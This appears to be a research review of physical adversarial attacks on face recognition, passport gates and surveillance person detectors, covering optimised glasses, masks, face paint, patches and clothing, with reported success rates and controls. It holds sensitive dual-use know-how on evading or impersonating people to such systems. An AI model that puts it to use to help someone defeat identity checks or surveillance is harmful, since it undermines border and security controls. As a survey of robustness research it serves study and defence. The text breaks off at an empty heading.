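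*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) limits this explanation. It found that such patterns are useful to models trained in the same general way, for example on labelled images, but that attacks hardly transfer between models trained in fundamentally different ways. Attacks may still transfer between face recognition models, many of which learn from labelled photographs of the same people.

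Even among these models, attacks transfer unevenly. Yang and colleagues found that attacks transferred well between models with similar architectures (the design of a network's layers) or similar training objectives. They also found that face recognition models differ in which parts of a face they rely on most, so an attack aimed at the region one model relies on most may miss the region that matters to another. In digital tests reported in *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition* (2024), six existing methods succeeded in 39% to 62% of attempts against a model related to the surrogate, but in 14% to 28% against FaceNet.

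A patch can also fit its surrogate model too closely. In *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Patches on Face Recognition with Generative Models*, Xiao, Gao and colleagues gradually allowed larger changes to a patch's pixels. Transfer to other models first improved and then declined, which suggests that the patch had begun to exploit peculiarities of the surrogate. They got better transfer by allowing only patterns that an image generator trained on faces could produce, because different recognition models responded more alike to these face-like features.

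Another remedy is to optimise over several surrogates at once, known as an ensemble:

$$p^{*} = \arg\min_{p} \; \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} S\big(f_k(A(x,p)),\, f_k(x_{\text{ref}})\big)$$

where $K$ is the number of surrogates and $f_k$ is the $k$-th one. A peculiarity of one model does little to lower this average, so the computer favours weaknesses that the models share, and an unfamiliar model is more likely to share them too. For image classifiers, *Scaling Laws for Black box Adversarial Attacks* (2024) found that the attack success rate rises in a regular way with the number of surrogates. With only a few, the result depends heavily on which ones the attacker picks.

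### Which knowledge of the target matters most

In *FACESEC*, Tong, Chen and colleagues (2021) measured what an attacker gains from knowing a model's architecture, its training data, both or neither. They attacked five models with faint noise and with three things a person could wear: spectacle frames, stickers and a face mask. They added all of these to image files, so the results don't account for the effects of printing and filming.

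Knowing a model's architecture usually helped the attacker far more than knowing its training data. The gap was largest for FaceNet, which stickers evaded in 92% of trials when the attacker knew only the architecture and 1% when the attacker knew only the training data. Against the other four models, stickers succeeded in 8% to 47% of trials with the architecture and 1% to 6% with the training data.

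These models were classifiers with a fixed list of 100 people, which Tong and colleagues made by retraining publicly available networks. If a surrogate and its target both began as the same public network, they shared more than their architecture, so the figures may overstate the effect of architecture alone.

The researchers also tested models that compare embeddings, as a passport gate does, at a threshold that accepts one impostor in 1,000, the limit Frontex recommended for gates. Noise computed on one version of FaceNet fooled another version trained on different data in 94% of trials. The rate was only around 50% between ArcFace models with the same training data but different architectures. *FACESEC* reports that impersonation with wearable items transferred between models less than 10% of the time in most cases.

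In tests on the classifiers, using an ensemble of four surrogate models instead of the best single one raised the success rate against FaceNet from 42% to 73% for noise, but only from 0% to 1% for stickers. The benefits of ensembles in digital noise experiments therefore may not extend to patches.

Later work has complicated the finding about architecture by showing that an attack's success can also depend on the face detector, which decides how to crop the picture. Croft, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition*, gave the attacker full knowledge of the recognition model but changed the detector. In the worst case, success fell from 100% to 22%. Averaging over several detectors and resizing methods during the optimisation recovered much of the loss, raising success from 66% to 90% in one combination. These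 attacks used faint noise, and a patch with broader shapes might be less affected by a different crop.

The painted patterns of Borsukiewicz and colleagues do not follow the architecture rule either. With the fixed set of colours, TransFace still recognised 96% of faces when the chevrons were optimised on TransFace itself, but 71% when they were optimised on FaceNet, which has a different architecture and different training data. The optimisation on TransFace had probably settled on a poor pattern, so the surrogate most like the target is not always the most useful one.

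When a patch optimised on one face recognition model also works against another, some of that apparent transfer may come simply from covering part of the face. The greyscale patch of Kaznacheev and colleagues, optimised on ArcFace, succeeded in 86% of digital trials against FaceNet and 81% against ArcFace. An unoptimised piece of another person's forehead succeeded in 68% against FaceNet but only 6% against ArcFace. Without this control, a reader could mistake FaceNet's sensitivity to a covered forehead for transfer.

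### Searching by queries

A designer who can only query a model can have a computer try random changes to the pattern, keep the one that lowers the similarity score most, and continue from there. Kaznacheev and colleagues built their patch this way, with a limit of between 10,000 and 20,000 queries.

Commercial services limit how fast customers can send queries. Kaznacheev and colleagues cite a limit of 20 a minute for the free version of Microsoft's Azure Face and a default of 10 a second for the paid one. Sending 10,000 queries would therefore take more than eight hours on the free version and about 17 minutes on the paid one. The researchers avoided such limits by querying an ArcFace model as a surrogate and relying on transfer to FaceNet.

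Combining surrogates with queries takes far fewer attempts. *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022) describes a method that computes an attack on an ensemble of surrogates, observes the target's response, and adjusts each surrogate's weight. With 20 surrogates, it almost always made image classifiers give a chosen wrong label within 50 queries. Those attacks altered image files and relied on feedback from the target after each attempt. A traveller at a passport gate learns only whether it opens, and would have to make each attempt in person, where staff may be watching.

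## Can patches defeat face recognition in physical tests?

People wearing printed or painted patterns have repeatedly evaded publicly available face recognition models in front of a real camera. In the best recent test on a commercial product, they evaded recognition in about half the trials. There is less evidence that patterns let people impersonate someone else, and much of it comes from models that choose among a short list of people.

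Success rates from different studies are hard to compare because some researchers count pictures or video frames, others count people, and their controls differ. A fair test needs a control because anything that covers part of a face can lower the similarity score. The useful figure is the difference in success rate between the optimised pattern and an ordinary one in the same place.

### The spectacle frames

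In the 2016 experiment, three of the researchers wore printed spectacle frames to try to mislead two classifiers, one trained to recognise 10 people and the other 143. They had full access to both models. Each wearer stood at a fixed distance from the camera in a room without outside windows, kept a neutral expression and moved their head slightly. The camera took 30 to 50 pictures per attempt.

Each wearer tried to dodge both models. In five of the six attempts, the model gave a wrong name in 97% to 100% of the pictures. In the sixth, the frames failed in every picture. Larger frames, which covered 10% of the face image, worked in 80% of pictures. That wearer was the only person in the model's training data who wore glasses, so the researchers suspect that the model associated glasses with him.

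The same team tested a new method in *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives* (2018). They trained a second network, called a generator, to produce patterns that resemble real spectacle designs and also mislead the recognition model. Three researchers again wore the spectacles, this time against four classifiers, and moved their heads up and down, sideways and in a circle. The new spectacles dodged recognition in an average of 97% of video frames, compared with 67% for the 2016 method under the same conditions. The older method's results varied widely between wearers, and for one of them it failed completely against three of the four classifiers.

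As a control, the researchers digitally added glasses frames with ordinary patterns to images. These frames caused a wrong answer in 3% to 22% of cases, depending on the model, so most of the effect came from optimising the pattern. The models had needed extra training to become this reliable. Before one of them had been trained on enough pictures of people in glasses, ordinary frames caused errors 27% of the time.

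Dodging with the new frames still succeeded in 96% of images when the researchers varied the light from that of a dim corridor to that of a bright shop. This success depended on including lighting changes in the optimisation. For one wearer, leaving them out reduced the average success rate from 88% to 40%. The effect of head position differed between models. Turning the head ten degrees away from the camera roughly halved the odds of dodging one architecture, while raising or lowering it by ten degrees tripled the odds of dodging the other.

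The researchers designed each pair of glasses to mislead a model they knew completely. They then ran the video frames that had misled it through a model with the other architecture, and between 20% and 52% of them misled that model too.

### A hat, a mask and a corridor

In *AdvHat*, Komkov and Petiushko (2019) attacked a public ArcFace model, which compares embeddings as a passport gate does. They printed a separate sticker for each of ten people, aged 5 to 36, to wear on the front of a hat. For comparison, they photographed each person in the hat without the sticker.

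With the sticker, nine of the ten people had a similarity of 0.2 or less to their own reference photograph. In most cases, the sticker lowered the score by more than 0.5. It had less effect on the two children under ten, whose scores were lower to begin with. Komkov and Petiushko give no success rate, because it would depend on the match threshold. They cite thresholds for this model from 0.328, where one in ten comparisons between strangers gives a false match, to 0.823, where one in 1,000 does. The nine low scores are below all of these thresholds, so the sticker would have prevented a match for those people at any of them.

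Those photographs showed people facing the camera in even light. Four of the participants then posed with their heads tilted or turned and under different lighting. The sticker still had an effect, but their similarity scores rose. They rose most when participants leaned back and less of the sticker was visible. The sticker also worked less well on other recognition models. The researchers considered the group too small for firm conclusions.

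Zolfi, Avidan and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Mask*, ran a larger test that imitated a surveillance camera. They optimised one pattern on pictures of 100 people who were not in the test, then printed it on fabric face masks for every participant to wear. The shared pattern was weaker than patterns tailored to each person, as expected, but only slightly. In digital tests, it lowered the average similarity from about 0.7 to about 0.1, and tailored patterns lowered it by about another 0.1.

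For the physical test, 15 men and 15 women each walked down a long corridor seven times, once in each of six masks and once without a mask. A network camera filmed them, and software detected their faces and used ArcFace to compare them with stored embeddings. The researchers had designed the pattern with full access to this model. They set the threshold at 0.38, at which one in 100 comparisons between strangers gives a false match. They had also digitally added masks to the reference photographs, which made the model better at recognising people in ordinary masks.

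| What the participant wore | Frames in which the system recognised them |
|---|---|
| No mask | 74.8% |
| Blue disposable mask | 53.0% |
| Mask with random colours | 54.8% |
| Mask showing the lower half of a man's face | 30.9% |
| Mask showing the lower half of a woman's face | 28.4% |
| Adversarial mask, fabric | 5.7% |
| Adversarial mask, paper | 4.6% |

The masks printed with part of a face are the most informative controls, because the optimised pattern also resembled a face. These controls caused a good part of the fall in recognition, but the optimised pattern lowered recognition much further. The optimised mask had a similar effect when the researchers ran the recordings through other public models.

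A surveillance system can check several frames before it identifies someone. To avoid false alarms, the system in this test identified a person only after recognising them in seven frames out of ten. It identified one of the 30 people in the adversarial fabric mask, but at least 25 of the 30 in every control mask, including the two masks with which it recognised people in less than a third of frames. A pattern that defeats recognition in most frames may therefore still fail to hide its wearer, because the system needs only one stretch of video in which it recognises the person often enough, perhaps when they are close and facing the camera.

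A border officer can ask a traveller to take off a mask, so this result matters mainly for cameras in public places. The attack was also easier in the test than it would be on a real street, because the researchers had built the system and knew its model.

### A forehead patch made without inside knowledge

Kaznacheev and colleagues worked without that advantage in 2025. They optimised their greyscale forehead patch using only the similarity scores that ArcFace returned, then tested the printed patch on ten people. In 60-second videos, the participants walked towards a camera and moved their heads naturally within a range of 15 degrees. The researchers added ten reference pictures of each participant to two public collections of faces and counted the video frames in which a model misidentified the wearer.

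ArcFace did so in 63% to 72% of frames, depending on the lighting and the collection. FaceNet, which was not used to design the patch, did so in 92% to 99%. But the researchers report no videos of people wearing a plain patch, so the physical test has no control. In their digital trials, a plain grey rectangle defeated ArcFace in about 2% of cases and FaceNet in 16% to 24%. FaceNet is sensitive to a covered forehead, as the earlier comparison with a piece of another person's forehead also suggested. That sensitivity probably explains part of its high figures, so the ArcFace result is better evidence that the optimised pattern works.

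In the ArcFace test, the forehead patch still failed in roughly 28% to 37% of frames. In the corridor test, people wearing masks printed with part of a face were recognisable in a similar share of frames, and the masks hid at most five of 30 people. The comparison is rough because the two tests used different cameras and counted errors differently, but it suggests that the forehead patch might not hide someone from a camera that watches them for several seconds.

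The range of test conditions is also unclear. The results include outdoor daylight, but Kaznacheev and colleagues describe the conditions as controlled and indoor when they discuss the study's limits. They did not test commercial products, and they expect human observers would often notice the patch.

### Painted faces and ten models

The most detailed recent evidence comes from tests of face paint that Borsukiewicz and colleagues published in March 2026. They wanted a pattern that anyone could wear, for instance at a protest, without knowing which model a camera used. They optimised stripes and chevrons on four models and chose the designs that worked best across models. Three people then painted the patterns on 20 volunteers from several ethnic backgrounds.

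Each volunteer posed with no paint, with a random pattern and with two optimised patterns: a chevron design with free choice of colours and a stripe design with a restricted set. The researchers photographed every face from the front, from both sides, and with the chin up and down, at two distances. Volunteers who normally wore glasses posed both with and without them. The researchers ran the resulting 1,120 photographs through ten public models. They set each model's threshold using the unpainted photographs and measured how accurately it recognised two pictures as the same person.

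Before the physical test, the researchers tried the patterns on photographs of other people. They used GPT-5.2 to redraw 92 pictures with the paint following the shape of the face. The table gives each model's accuracy in both tests with the chevron design, the best of the optimised patterns.

| Model | No paint | Random pattern, painted | Best pattern, painted | Best pattern, generated images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
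| FaceNet, trained on VGGFace2 | 99.5% | 90.8% | 48.7% | 16.2% |
| FaceNet, trained on CASIA-WebFace | 98.6% | 90.0% | 55.3% | 3.5% |
| IResNet50, trained on synthetic faces (SFace) | 98.9% | 90.2% | 68.0% | 4.1% |
| IResNet50, trained on synthetic faces (IDiff-Face) | 98.6% | 90.7% | 78.7% | 36.5% |
| IResNet50, trained on real faces | 99.4% | 95.7% | 80.1% | 31.0% |
| TransFace | 100% | 97.1% | 90.7% | 49.7% |
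| SwinFace | 99.7% | 98.5% | 94.1% | 48.7% |
| EdgeFace | 100% | 98.4% | 94.4% | 44.2% |
| IResNet100 | 100% | 98.4% | 95.0% | 11.7% |
| IResNet18 | 100% | 99.0% | 97.2% | 16.8% |
| Mean | 99.5% | 94.9% | 80.2% | 26.2% |

Even a random pattern of paint lowered mean accuracy by 4.6 percentage points. The best pattern lowered it by 19.3 points, to 80.2%, so optimisation accounts for about 15 points. That mean describes few of the models well, because five stayed above 90%, averaging 94%, while the other five averaged 66%.

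Three of the five resistant models, TransFace, SwinFace and EdgeFace, are transformers, a newer network design that relates distant parts of an image. The researchers had optimised the best pattern on TransFace, yet it caused errors in less than a tenth of comparisons on that model. Both versions of FaceNet, an older model, did much worse.

Age and size don't fully explain the differences between models. The three IResNet models in the lower and middle rows without synthetic training data were trained on the same real faces and differ mainly in their number of layers. The smallest and largest barely declined, while the middle one fell to 80%. An attacker who knew only a model's general family would have had little idea how well the paint would work.

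The generated images were a poor guide to the size of the effect. In those images, accuracy was 26% with the best pattern and 69% with the restricted stripes. On real faces, it was 80% and 83%. The three patterns ranked in the same order in both tests, but the results for some models differed greatly. IResNet100, for example, was among the most vulnerable models in the generated images and among the most resistant in the physical test.

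The researchers point to the quality of their own photographs as the explanation. They took all the pictures of each person on one day, in consistent light, so two unpainted pictures of the same person had very similar embeddings. The paint moved the scores noticeably towards the threshold but often not past it. The researchers also checked whether the image generator had changed people's faces. When it redrew pictures without any pattern, the models still recognised at least 98% of them.

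The generated images, by contrast, began as ordinary photographs of public figures, taken at different times and places. The physical test therefore changed both the paint and the photographs, and the gap between 26% and 80% reflects both changes. On a street, where a system may compare a blurred face with an old photograph, genuine scores are lower even without paint, so the same paint might be enough to prevent a match. Borsukiewicz and colleagues expect the paint to work better in searches of very large databases, which they did not test.

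Several volunteers also reported that they could not unlock their phones with Apple's Face ID while wearing an optimised pattern. The researchers suspect that the phone uses a strict threshold. They did not study these failures systematically, and they give neither the number of attempts nor a comparison with the random pattern, so the reports are weak evidence about a commercial product. They acknowledge that, in most situations, covering the face would be a simpler and stronger way to stay anonymous.

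### A commercial camera

Tests of complete systems are rare. Wang and colleagues list 26 studies of physical attacks published from 2016 to 2024 that used laboratory set-ups, and only four that used end-to-end systems, such as phones that unlock with a face. Leonenkova and colleagues added a test of a commercial recognition camera in March 2026. They had no access to its model, so they optimised patches on three public models and relied on them transferring to the camera's model.

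Five volunteers, already enrolled as authorised users, each held a phone displaying a patch near their mouth. An attempt succeeded if the camera no longer identified the volunteer correctly. The two versions of the new method described earlier succeeded in 48% and 56% of attempts, compared with 24% to 28% for three older methods, also shown on the phone.

One of those earlier methods, the adversarial mask, succeeded in 28% of trials in this test, after hiding 29 of 30 people in the corridor. Part of the difference must come from the change of target, because the mask's designers knew the model used in the corridor, while nobody in this test knew the camera's model. But a phone screen also covers less of the face than a mask, and the two studies counted success differently, so the figures can't show how much better the commercial product resisted the attack.

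The researchers report that the camera still recognised people who held up a phone showing a black screen, a white screen or a random pattern, so the phone alone did not cause the failures. They give no rates for these controls. The camera could also still find a face, with higher average confidence for the new patches than for the earlier ones, which suggests that the new patches misled the recognition model and did not simply hide the face from the detector.

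The same study also tested Face++, the online service from the 2016 experiments. Its similarity scores for patched faces were between 0.76 and 0.80 for all five methods. Without the score for an unpatched face, or the match threshold, these figures do not show whether anyone avoided recognition.

The camera test shows that a patch designed on public models can interfere with a product whose workings the attacker does not know. The test included only five people, so it gives at best a rough idea of the success rate. It also involved access control, where users gain little by avoiding recognition. Someone using the same method to avoid a match on a police watchlist would have to walk past the camera holding a phone to their face.

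### The dodging results side by side

The table lists the seven dodging experiments. "White-box" means that the researchers knew the target model's internals when they designed the pattern.

| Study | People | Pattern | Target | Control | Result with the optimised pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectacle frames, 2016 | 3 | Printed frames | Two public-type classifiers, white-box | No frames: all pictures correct | Wrong name in 97–100% of pictures in five of six attempts |
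| *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives* | 3 | Printed frames | Four classifiers, white-box | Ordinary frames, added digitally: 3–22% wrong | Wrong name in 97% of video frames |
| Komkov and Petiushko | 10 | Sticker on a hat | Public ArcFace model, white-box | Same hat without the sticker | Similarity of 0.2 or less for nine people |
| Zolfi and colleagues | 30 | Fabric mask | Public ArcFace model, white-box | Other masks: at least 25 people identified | One person identified |
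| Kaznacheev and colleagues | 10 | Forehead patch | Public ArcFace and FaceNet models, black-box | None in the physical test | Errors in 63–72% of frames (ArcFace) and 92–99% (FaceNet) |
| Borsukiewicz and colleagues | 20 | Face paint | Ten public models, mostly by transfer | Random paint: 94.9% mean accuracy | 80.2% mean accuracy |
| Leonenkova and colleagues | 5 | Phone screen | Commercial camera, black-box | Blank or random screen: still recognised, no rate given | Dodging in 48–56% of trials |

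The highest success rates come mostly from white-box tests and from tests on FaceNet. Only the corridor experiment in the table measured whether a system following a person through a video would eventually identify them. For a police camera, that matters more than the share of frames in which recognition failed.

### Why impersonation is harder

An impersonation patch has to move the wearer's embedding towards that of one particular person. This is harder with a printed patch because ink, paper, lighting and the camera all alter the pattern slightly, and each alteration can move the embedding away from the target. An attacker who only wants to avoid being recognised can often tolerate these shifts, but they can make an impersonation attempt fail.

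The 2018 tests of spectacle frames provide the best physical comparison of dodging and impersonation, because the same people attempted both attacks on the same models. In image files, dodging always succeeded and impersonation succeeded in 88% to 100% of attempts, depending on the model. When people wore the printed spectacles, dodging worked in 97% of video frames, but impersonation in 68%.

Even the 68% average is inflated, because it excludes targets that the researchers abandoned. They picked targets at random and tried another whenever an impersonation failed, going through 22 targets to obtain 12 results. The failures came mainly from designs with extreme colours that the printer could not reproduce. If the ten abandoned targets counted as complete failures, the average would be about 37%. Among the remaining 12, success ranged from 3% of frames to 100%. When the researchers counted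 only answers above a confidence threshold, four of the 12 impersonations failed in every frame.

The 2016 experiment also had mixed results. Four of its six impersonations succeeded in 88% to 100% of pictures, and the other two in 16%. When matches had to meet a confidence threshold, those two never succeeded, and the other four succeeded in 48% to 100% of pictures. The researchers suggested that some people are especially hard for a given wearer to imitate because other people the model can recognize lie between the two. If a patch is strong enough to move the wearer away from their own identity, the model may then classify the wearer as one of these others.

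These averages could understate the danger at a passport gate. A gate needs only one matching frame, so an impersonation that works in a tenth of frames could be enough if those frames score above the gate's threshold.

However, the classifiers in both experiments made impersonation easier in one respect. They chose among 10 or 143 known people, and without a threshold they had to name one of them. An impersonator needed only to look more like the target than like anyone else on the list. At a gate, the score must also pass the match threshold.

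### Physical impersonation beyond short lists

Some studies have attempted impersonation against models that compare embeddings. Singh, Araki and Kakizaki (2022), in *Powerful Physical Adversarial Examples Against Practical Face Recognition Systems*, studied an attacker who submits a printed photograph when registering with a system. They altered photographs so that a recognition model would match them to another person, then filmed the prints from a range of angles under four combinations of brightness and light colour. Nobody wore a patch, so the test didn't include the difficulties of a curved, moving face.

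Their strongest attack combined a spectacle-shaped patch with a faint change to the rest of the face. In the physical test, it succeeded on average 2.39 times as often as the conventional method when they knew the model (white-box), and 4.74 times as often when they did not (black-box). Since no success rate can exceed 100%, the conventional method succeeded in at most 42% of white-box trials and 21% of black-box ones. The researchers printed only images that had already worked digitally, so these limits apply to a selection that favoured the attacks.

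This kind of attack is suited to offices that accept printed photographs. Both it and the enrolment attack described earlier, which succeeded against two commercial products, depend on tampering with the reference image, so a traveller with somebody else's genuine passport cannot use either.

A patch worn during recognition comes closest to that traveller's problem. Liu, Shen and colleagues (*EAP*, 2024) designed printed patches for impersonation without access to the target model. To help the patches work on unfamiliar models, they varied the image's position, angle and size during optimisation and used an ensemble of models whose members changed at random. They tested the method on commercial recognition services from Face++, Baidu, Tencent, Microsoft and Huawei, and report that it can impersonate people in both digital and physical settings. *Face De-Identification* reports that other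 researchers have attempted impersonation with patterned face masks and medical bandages, and describes physical and commercial tests of the masks.

A worn patch can therefore let someone impersonate another person on systems other than the short-list classifiers of 2016 and 2018. But Liu and colleagues attacked general-purpose products for comparing face images, not supervised passport gates.

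## Can patches hide people from surveillance cameras?

Clothing with a computed pattern can hide its wearer from a recent person detector in most frames of a video, at least when the designers knew the detector. The famous patterns from 2019 and 2020 have little effect on most newer models, although the method behind them still works. Even a good pattern may not hide someone the whole time they walk past a camera, because surveillance software can link frames and combine footage from several cameras.

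### Why every candidate box matters

Unlike a face recognition system, a person detector flags anyone it finds without comparing them to a stored photograph. One pattern can therefore work for many wearers, but it has to lower many detection scores at once.

YOLOv2, a detector from 2017 that became the usual target for this research, divides a picture into cells 32 pixels wide and proposes five boxes in each. A picture 416 pixels square gives 13 × 13 × 5, or 845, candidate boxes, and many of them may overlap the same person. Wu, Lim and colleagues (2019), in *Making an Invisibility Cloak*, point out that if a pattern defeats only the most confident box, the software simply keeps the next one. Their optimisation therefore penalises all the boxes together:

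$$L_{\text{obj}}(P) = \mathbb{E}_{\theta, I} \sum_{i} \max \{ S_i + 1,\; 0 \}^2$$

Here $P$ is the pattern and $S_i$ is the detector's raw score for box $i$, which is positive if the detector finds a person there. As in expectation over transformation, the average covers many pictures $I$ and random changes $\theta$. Suppose three boxes cover someone and score 2, 0 and -3. Their penalties are 9, 1 and 0, so the computer adjusts the pattern mainly to lower the score of the first box, which is the most likely to reveal the person, and ignores the third, whose score is already well below zero.

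The pattern must also keep working as the wearer turns, swings their arms and creases the fabric.

### The board, the T-shirt and the sweatshirt

Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, computed a pattern for a cardboard square about 40 cm wide that a person holds in front of their body. When they added the pattern to image files, the detector YOLOv2 found only 26% of the people it had found in the unaltered images. With a square of random noise instead, it still found 87%, so covering part of the body explains little of the effect.

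They also filmed people holding a printed patch and judged that it worked quite well, but did not report how often it worked. The patch had to be held in the right place, because the optimisation had always put it at the centre of the person. The patch also transferred poorly to Faster R-CNN, a detector that first picks out promising regions and then classifies them.

A shirt creases in ways a board does not. To account for this, Xu, Zhang and colleagues filmed people moving in a shirt with a checkerboard print (*Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World*, 2019). They measured how the corners of the squares shifted between frames and applied similar distortions to the adversarial pattern while optimising it. They then filmed people walking in the finished shirts. The table gives the share of frames in which each attack succeeded.

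| Pattern on the shirt | YOLOv2, digital | YOLOv2, physical | Faster R-CNN, digital | Faster R-CNN, physical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 board pattern | 24% | 18% | 22% | 14% |
| New pattern, no model of folds | 48% | 37% | 34% | 26% |
| New pattern, with folds | 74% | 57% | 61% | 47% |

The shirt worked well up to about 4 metres from the camera and 20 degrees off centre. At 30 degrees part of the pattern was out of view, and beyond 7 metres the camera could not capture it clearly. Against YOLOv2 at close range, the shirt succeeded in 63% of frames when the wearer ran in place, but in only 32% when they sat down, which hid more of the shirt. In digital tests, a pattern optimised for one of the two detectors succeeded against the other in 10% to 13% of frames.

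The sweatshirts that Wu and colleagues printed hid the wearer from the detector YOLOv2 in about half of their photographs, and worked poorly against other detectors. The patterns had worked much better when added digitally to images. In those tests, a pattern designed to fool YOLOv2 lowered the average precision of one version of another detector, Faster R-CNN, from 82% to 22%, while a plain grey patch lowered it to 50%.

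To find out why the patches became less effective, the researchers put paper patches on printed photographs of people and photographed them. These "paper dolls" had no moving body or fabric, yet the patches did only slightly better than on large posters. The researchers concluded that the camera's processing, pixelation and compression cause most of the loss. In their experiments, simulating creases made the patterns less effective, perhaps because it made the optimisation harder. Xu and colleagues, who had measured the creases on a real shirt, found the opposite.

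Movement and viewing angle remained problems. *3D Invisible Cloak*, a study of clothing designed against YOLOv2, reports success rates of up to 100% for people standing still and 77% for people moving. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2022) warned in *Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World* that success could drop sharply when the camera angle changed, so they covered whole garments with a repeating pattern, part of which would face the camera from any side.

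### Do the early patterns still work?

Patches mostly fail to hide people from surveillance cameras. In *AdvSerial*, Huang, Ren and colleagues (2026) put patterns that earlier researchers had optimised for YOLOv2 on simulated clothing and tested them against small versions of YOLOv8, YOLOv10 and YOLOv12, which date from 2023 to 2025. These detectors found 92% to 97% of people wearing the 2019 board pattern and 93% to 97% of those wearing the T-shirt pattern. The comparison has no control with ordinary clothes, so even the few misses may have had other causes.

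One exception was Sparse4D-v3, a driving model that combines information over time. The T-shirt pattern raised its failure rate from 36% to 65%. But the model already failed often without any pattern, and it is not a surveillance product.

The 2019 attack method remains more effective against newer detectors than the original patterns. In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, Yan, Hu and colleagues (2026) appear to have used it to optimise a new patch for each detector they tested. In image files, these patches reduced mAP to about 16% on both YOLOv8 and YOLOv9, from a baseline they define as 100%. The researchers' own patch reduced it to about 7%. They also tested a printed patch, but only at distances of up to 1.5 metres, much closer than most surveillance cameras are to the people they film.

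Newer detectors seem to resist patches made for other detectors better than patches made for them. *Network transferability of adversarial patches in real-time object detection* (2024) compared 280 patches across 28 models and found YOLOv9 and YOLOv10 the most robust. An old pattern copied from the internet is therefore unlikely to work, but someone who can optimise a new one against the detector in use may still succeed.

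### Filming the new clothes

Huang and colleagues designed a new pattern for elevated cameras, optimising it over short sequences of movement as well as single pictures. They printed it on clothing and filmed people wearing it with a commercial surveillance camera, mounted at 3 metres indoors and 5 metres outdoors. YOLOv5, the detector they had designed this version to evade, detected people in ordinary clothes in every frame. It detected people in the patterned clothes in 9% of frames when they stood, 16% when they ran and 36% when they walked.

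The researchers suggest that moving limbs cover parts of the pattern and expose more of the body's shape. Movement mattered more with the repeating pattern from 2022, which left people visible in 8% of frames when they stood but 53% when they walked. Testing clothing on people standing still can therefore make it look much more effective than it would be for someone walking past a camera.

Detection generally got worse as people walked from 5 to 30 metres away, the opposite of what the T-shirt study found. Faster R-CNN and Deformable DETR, a detector built on the transformer design, found them more reliably up close than at medium and long range. A distant person fills fewer pixels, which gives the detector less information, and a pattern across the whole outfit probably survives blurring better than one on the front of a shirt. Versions of the pattern designed for YOLOv2 and YOLOv3 failed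 almost completely from some angles behind the wearer.

Patches can also fool transformer-based detectors such as Deformable DETR. In simulation, patterns optimised on YOLO models succeeded against Deformable DETR in 16% to 62% of cases, and a pattern optimised on Deformable DETR succeeded against YOLO models in about 74%. With the new pattern optimised on YOLOv2, the share of people detected fell to 64% for YOLOv8 and 67% for YOLOv10, but stayed at 92% for YOLOv12, the newest YOLO model in the study.

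Success rates in these studies depend partly on the detector's confidence cut-off, which the operator controls. Xu and colleagues ignored detections with a confidence below 0.7, while Huang and colleagues used 0.5. With a lower cut-off, a detector finds more people in patterned clothes but also raises more false alarms.

### Visible and infrared cameras together

A thermal camera records heat, so a pattern made only of coloured ink does not show up in its images. *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern* (Zhu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with clothing that combines printed fabric and aluminium film, which looks different from fabric in thermal images. Five volunteers wore the clothing indoors and outdoors, from morning to nightfall, while the researchers collected 5,220 pairs of visible and thermal images from every side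 at distances of 2 to 15 metres.

The researchers optimised the clothing with full knowledge of the four detectors. Three combine the two images at different stages of processing, and the fourth runs YOLOv11, a 2024 model, separately on each image.

| Detector | Missed in ordinary clothes | Missed in random pattern | Missed in optimised clothes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combines the images at the start | 15.2% | 15.6% | 73.5% |
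| Combines them midway | 19.6% | 21.5% | 76.5% |
| Combines the final results | 15.3% | 15.3% | 79.2% |
| YOLOv11, visible image | 9.4% | 8.8% | 61.2% |
| YOLOv11, thermal image | 11.6% | 9.7% | 64.4% |

The optimised clothes had an average success rate of 71%, down from 99.6% in digital tests. The detectors also missed some people in the control tests, so the clothes added between 52 and 64 percentage points.

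The two YOLOv11 rows give each camera's miss rate separately, so they only set limits on how often a person escaped both. Both detectors missed the wearer in between about 26% of image pairs (61.2 + 64.4 - 100), if the misses overlapped as little as possible, and 61%, if they overlapped as much as possible. A system that raises an alarm when either camera finds someone would therefore have caught the wearer in at least 39% of pairs.

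The clothing's effect on detectors it was not optimised on also varied. In digital tests, clothing optimised on any one of the three combined detectors hid people from YOLOv11 in at most 1% of cases. A single design optimised on all four systems hid people in 99% of cases from a pair of Deformable DETR detectors that had not been used to optimise it.

A guard or an operator watching the video could still notice such clothes. *Thermally Activated Dual-Modal Adversarial Clothing against AI Surveillance Systems* (2025) describes a garment that looks plain black until a heating layer reveals the pattern, so the wearer doesn't have to look unusual all the time.

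### From missed frames to a lost track

Many surveillance systems run a tracker, software that links the boxes from successive frames into one path for each person. If the detector misses someone briefly, the tracker can often pick up the same path afterwards. *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems* (Dela Cruz, Santos and Navarro, 2026) therefore argues that a patch's success at hiding someone in single frames is a poor measure of the threat, and that researchers should also ask whether the system keeps matching each path to the right person.

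An early result suggested that tracking is a strong obstacle to attacks aimed only at the detector, but not to attacks on the tracker. Using driving video, Jia, Lu and colleagues (2019) found in *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* that a detector-only attack had to succeed more than 98% of the time to affect tracking, while an attack designed to mislead the tracker succeeded almost every time after altering an average of three frames. *PapMOT* (2025) also targets the tracker, using printed patches that disrupt how it links frames.

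Huang and colleagues tested their clothing pattern on four trackers and found large differences.

| Tracker | Tracking failures without the pattern | Tracking failures with it | Longest gap without the pattern | Longest gap with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSORT | 8% | 57% | 10 frames | 74 frames |
| ByteTrack | 8% | 89% | 8 frames | 47 frames |
| QDTrack | 15% | 29% | 13 frames | 13 frames |
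| SiamRPN++ | 5% | 6% | 6 frames | 8 frames |

DeepSORT and ByteTrack depend on the detector for their boxes, so they lose the person when the boxes stop. At 25 frames a second, the camera's rate in the physical tests, a gap of 74 frames lasts about three seconds. QDTrack also compares a person's appearance between frames, which helped it recover. SiamRPN++ was barely affected because it searches each frame for something that looks like the person it is already following. But it must be given that person's starting position, so it can't replace a detector that finds new people.

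### What a per-frame miss rate means

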